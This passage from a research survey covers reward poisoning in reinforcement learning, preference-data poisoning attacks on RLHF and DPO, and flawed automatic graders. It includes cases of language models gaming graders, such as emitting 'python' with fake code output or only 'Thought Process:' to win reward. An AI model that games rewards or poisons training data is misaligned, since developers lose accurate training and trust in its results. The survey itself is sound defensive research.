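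*Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for balancing two goals: making rewards informative, so that the agent learns quickly, and making them sparse, so that people can interpret them. The method also guarantees that an optimal policy under the new rewards belongs to a set of target policies. One use is in educational games and training simulators, where the learner is a person who has to make sense of the rewards.

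*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that the method worked well in two navigation tasks. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) continue this work in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, where an expert designs informative, interpretable rewards for a learner. Devidze and colleagues keep rewards sparse so that people can see what the agent is being taught, whereas an attacker may change only a few rewards so that nobody notices.

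### Tasks that resist cheap changes

In the two-state example, anyone who can edit the rewards can set each of the four rewards separately. In larger systems, the reward is often a function of features, such as a vehicle's speed and its distance from the kerb. Changing the weight of one feature changes the rewards for many actions at once.

This can make some policies impossible to teach. Suppose three actions in a state have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The middle action's reward is always the average of the other two, so no weights can make it the unique best action. Similarly, Zhang and Parkes's state-only rewards can't make "always move" the unique best policy.

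*When Can You Poison Rewards?* turns this observation into a test for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The test finds the largest margin by which the target action can beat all others in every state the target policy visits, while keeping the rewards for target actions unchanged and the weights within a fixed limit.

If the margin is positive, an attacker can teach any no-regret learner the target policy with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the margin is zero or negative, at least one standard learning algorithm resists all such attacks, although its designers did nothing to make it robust.

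The experiments used three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run, and balancing a pendulum upright. The attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill, the robot to run backwards, and the pendulum to stay at a right angle. Since these tasks aren't linear, the researchers first trained a neural network to find features that made them approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 cases that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attack achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

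The test therefore predicted the results well, though 7% to 12% of the attacks still worked on cases it had classed as robust. Robustness depended partly on the features the network learned, which differed between training runs, so the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The proof gives no guarantee for the original, non-linear task.

This kind of robustness also restricts developers, because features that rule out small changes in favour of a policy do so even when a developer wants to teach that policy for good reasons. A task that resists one target policy may still be vulnerable to another, so a developer would have to run the test for every policy that could do harm.

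### Models trained on human preferences

Language model developers rarely write a reward for each situation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

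*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* applies the inducement constraint to this setting. Its attacker tries to add as few comparisons as possible to a clean data set. In the simplest version of RLHF, the learned rewards must make the target policy beat every neighbour by a margin, exactly as in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack. The paper proves how many added comparisons are enough, and these numbers grow with the size of the clean data set.

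For DPO, the minimum number of comparisons an attacker needs also grows with the distance between the target policy and the reference model where training starts. But the formula subtracts the number of clean comparisons, so with a large data set the minimum can fall below zero, where it no longer constrains the attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* says the earlier result shows that attackers need a number of comparisons proportional to the clean data. This overstates the result, because proving that a number is sufficient doesn't prove that it is necessary.

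*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* itself proves a minimum for attackers who can only flip existing labels, so that the worse response counts as the better one. It uses the gradient of the training loss, a vector that determines how training adjusts the model. Training settles where the gradient is zero. To make it settle at the target policy, the flips have to cancel the gradient that the clean data produces there. Each flip can contribute a vector of length at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO, so

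number of flips ≥ (length of the gradient at the target policy) / 2β

If the gradient has length 10 and β is 0.1, at least 50 labels have to be wrong for training to end exactly at that policy. With fewer wrong labels, it might still end at another bad one. Like Ma and colleagues' bound, this minimum gives a tolerance, and it applies equally to annotators' mistakes. The paper also gives conditions that rule out any successful attack with up to a chosen number of flips. They are easiest to meet when the comparisons are varied, because flips that push the model in different directions are hard to combine.

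Both papers prove their results for log-linear policies, in which each response has fixed features and training adjusts only their weights. A full language model also changes its internal features as it learns. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that the effect of a flip then generally depends on the model's current parameters, so the minimum no longer follows and the tolerance is only an analogy.

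### Models trained with automatic graders

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic grader that scores an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The grader might compare the answer with a solution or run a program against tests. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are otherwise random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.3, which is a perfect grader's reward of 1 or 0 multiplied by 0.5, plus 0.3. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best. An exact planner would therefore choose the same policy as with a perfect grader, even though the errors are far larger than a tolerance based only on error size would allow.

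*Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls the multiplier J and defines it as the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. According to the paper's theory, a model learns more slowly as J gets smaller, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that the experiments in *Rate or Fate?* with a small model that writes Python programs agreed with the theory. But false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

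Other results in the review fit less well. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the grader's verdict reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct grading. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, entirely random rewards improved a mathematics model by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some suspect that the model had already seen the test questions.

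Many real grading errors aren't random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used deliberately flawed graders to train two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They measured the models' real performance with a separate, perfect grader.

| Error in the grader | Effect on real performance |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
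| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

When the grader rejected a common format, the models learned to avoid it and then improved as usual. When it accepted answers that were close to correct, after about 50 training steps nearly every answer passed, so the models had little left to learn from.

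The two errors involving the word have the same form, and the inducement constraint doesn't distinguish between them. Any answer containing the word earns 1, so a policy that uses the word and answers wrongly earns as much as one that always answers correctly. An exact planner would be indifferent between the two policies.

What the models learned depended on the text that came with each word. "Certainly" usually introduced ordinary reasoning, which was mostly correct. "Python" came with imitation program code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as the code's output. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 86% of answers were correct with a perfect grader, 64% with the "Certainly" error and under 1% with the "python" error.

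Collapse could follow even when the rate of false positives was very low at the start of training. An error rate is measured on the answers a model currently gives, and training changes those answers. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand at first can affect nearly all of them later. Developers who test a grader only on a fixed set of answers may therefore miss such a flaw. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

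Unlike attacks, accidental errors aren't chosen to harm the developer, so results showing that an attack of a certain size can succeed don't show that a mistake of the same size will do damage. But training makes any behaviour that earns high reward more frequent, so an accidental flaw can become serious without an attacker. In one study in the review, a language model served as the grader and tended to accept answers merely because they began like a piece of reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the answers from the model in training consisted only of "Thought Process:".

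The evidence on graders is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

Using a correct grader occasionally can limit the damage. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a correct grader at every tenth training step was enough to let models that had stopped improving too early eventually catch up. Preventing a collapse took a correct grader at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that the faulty grader rewarded.
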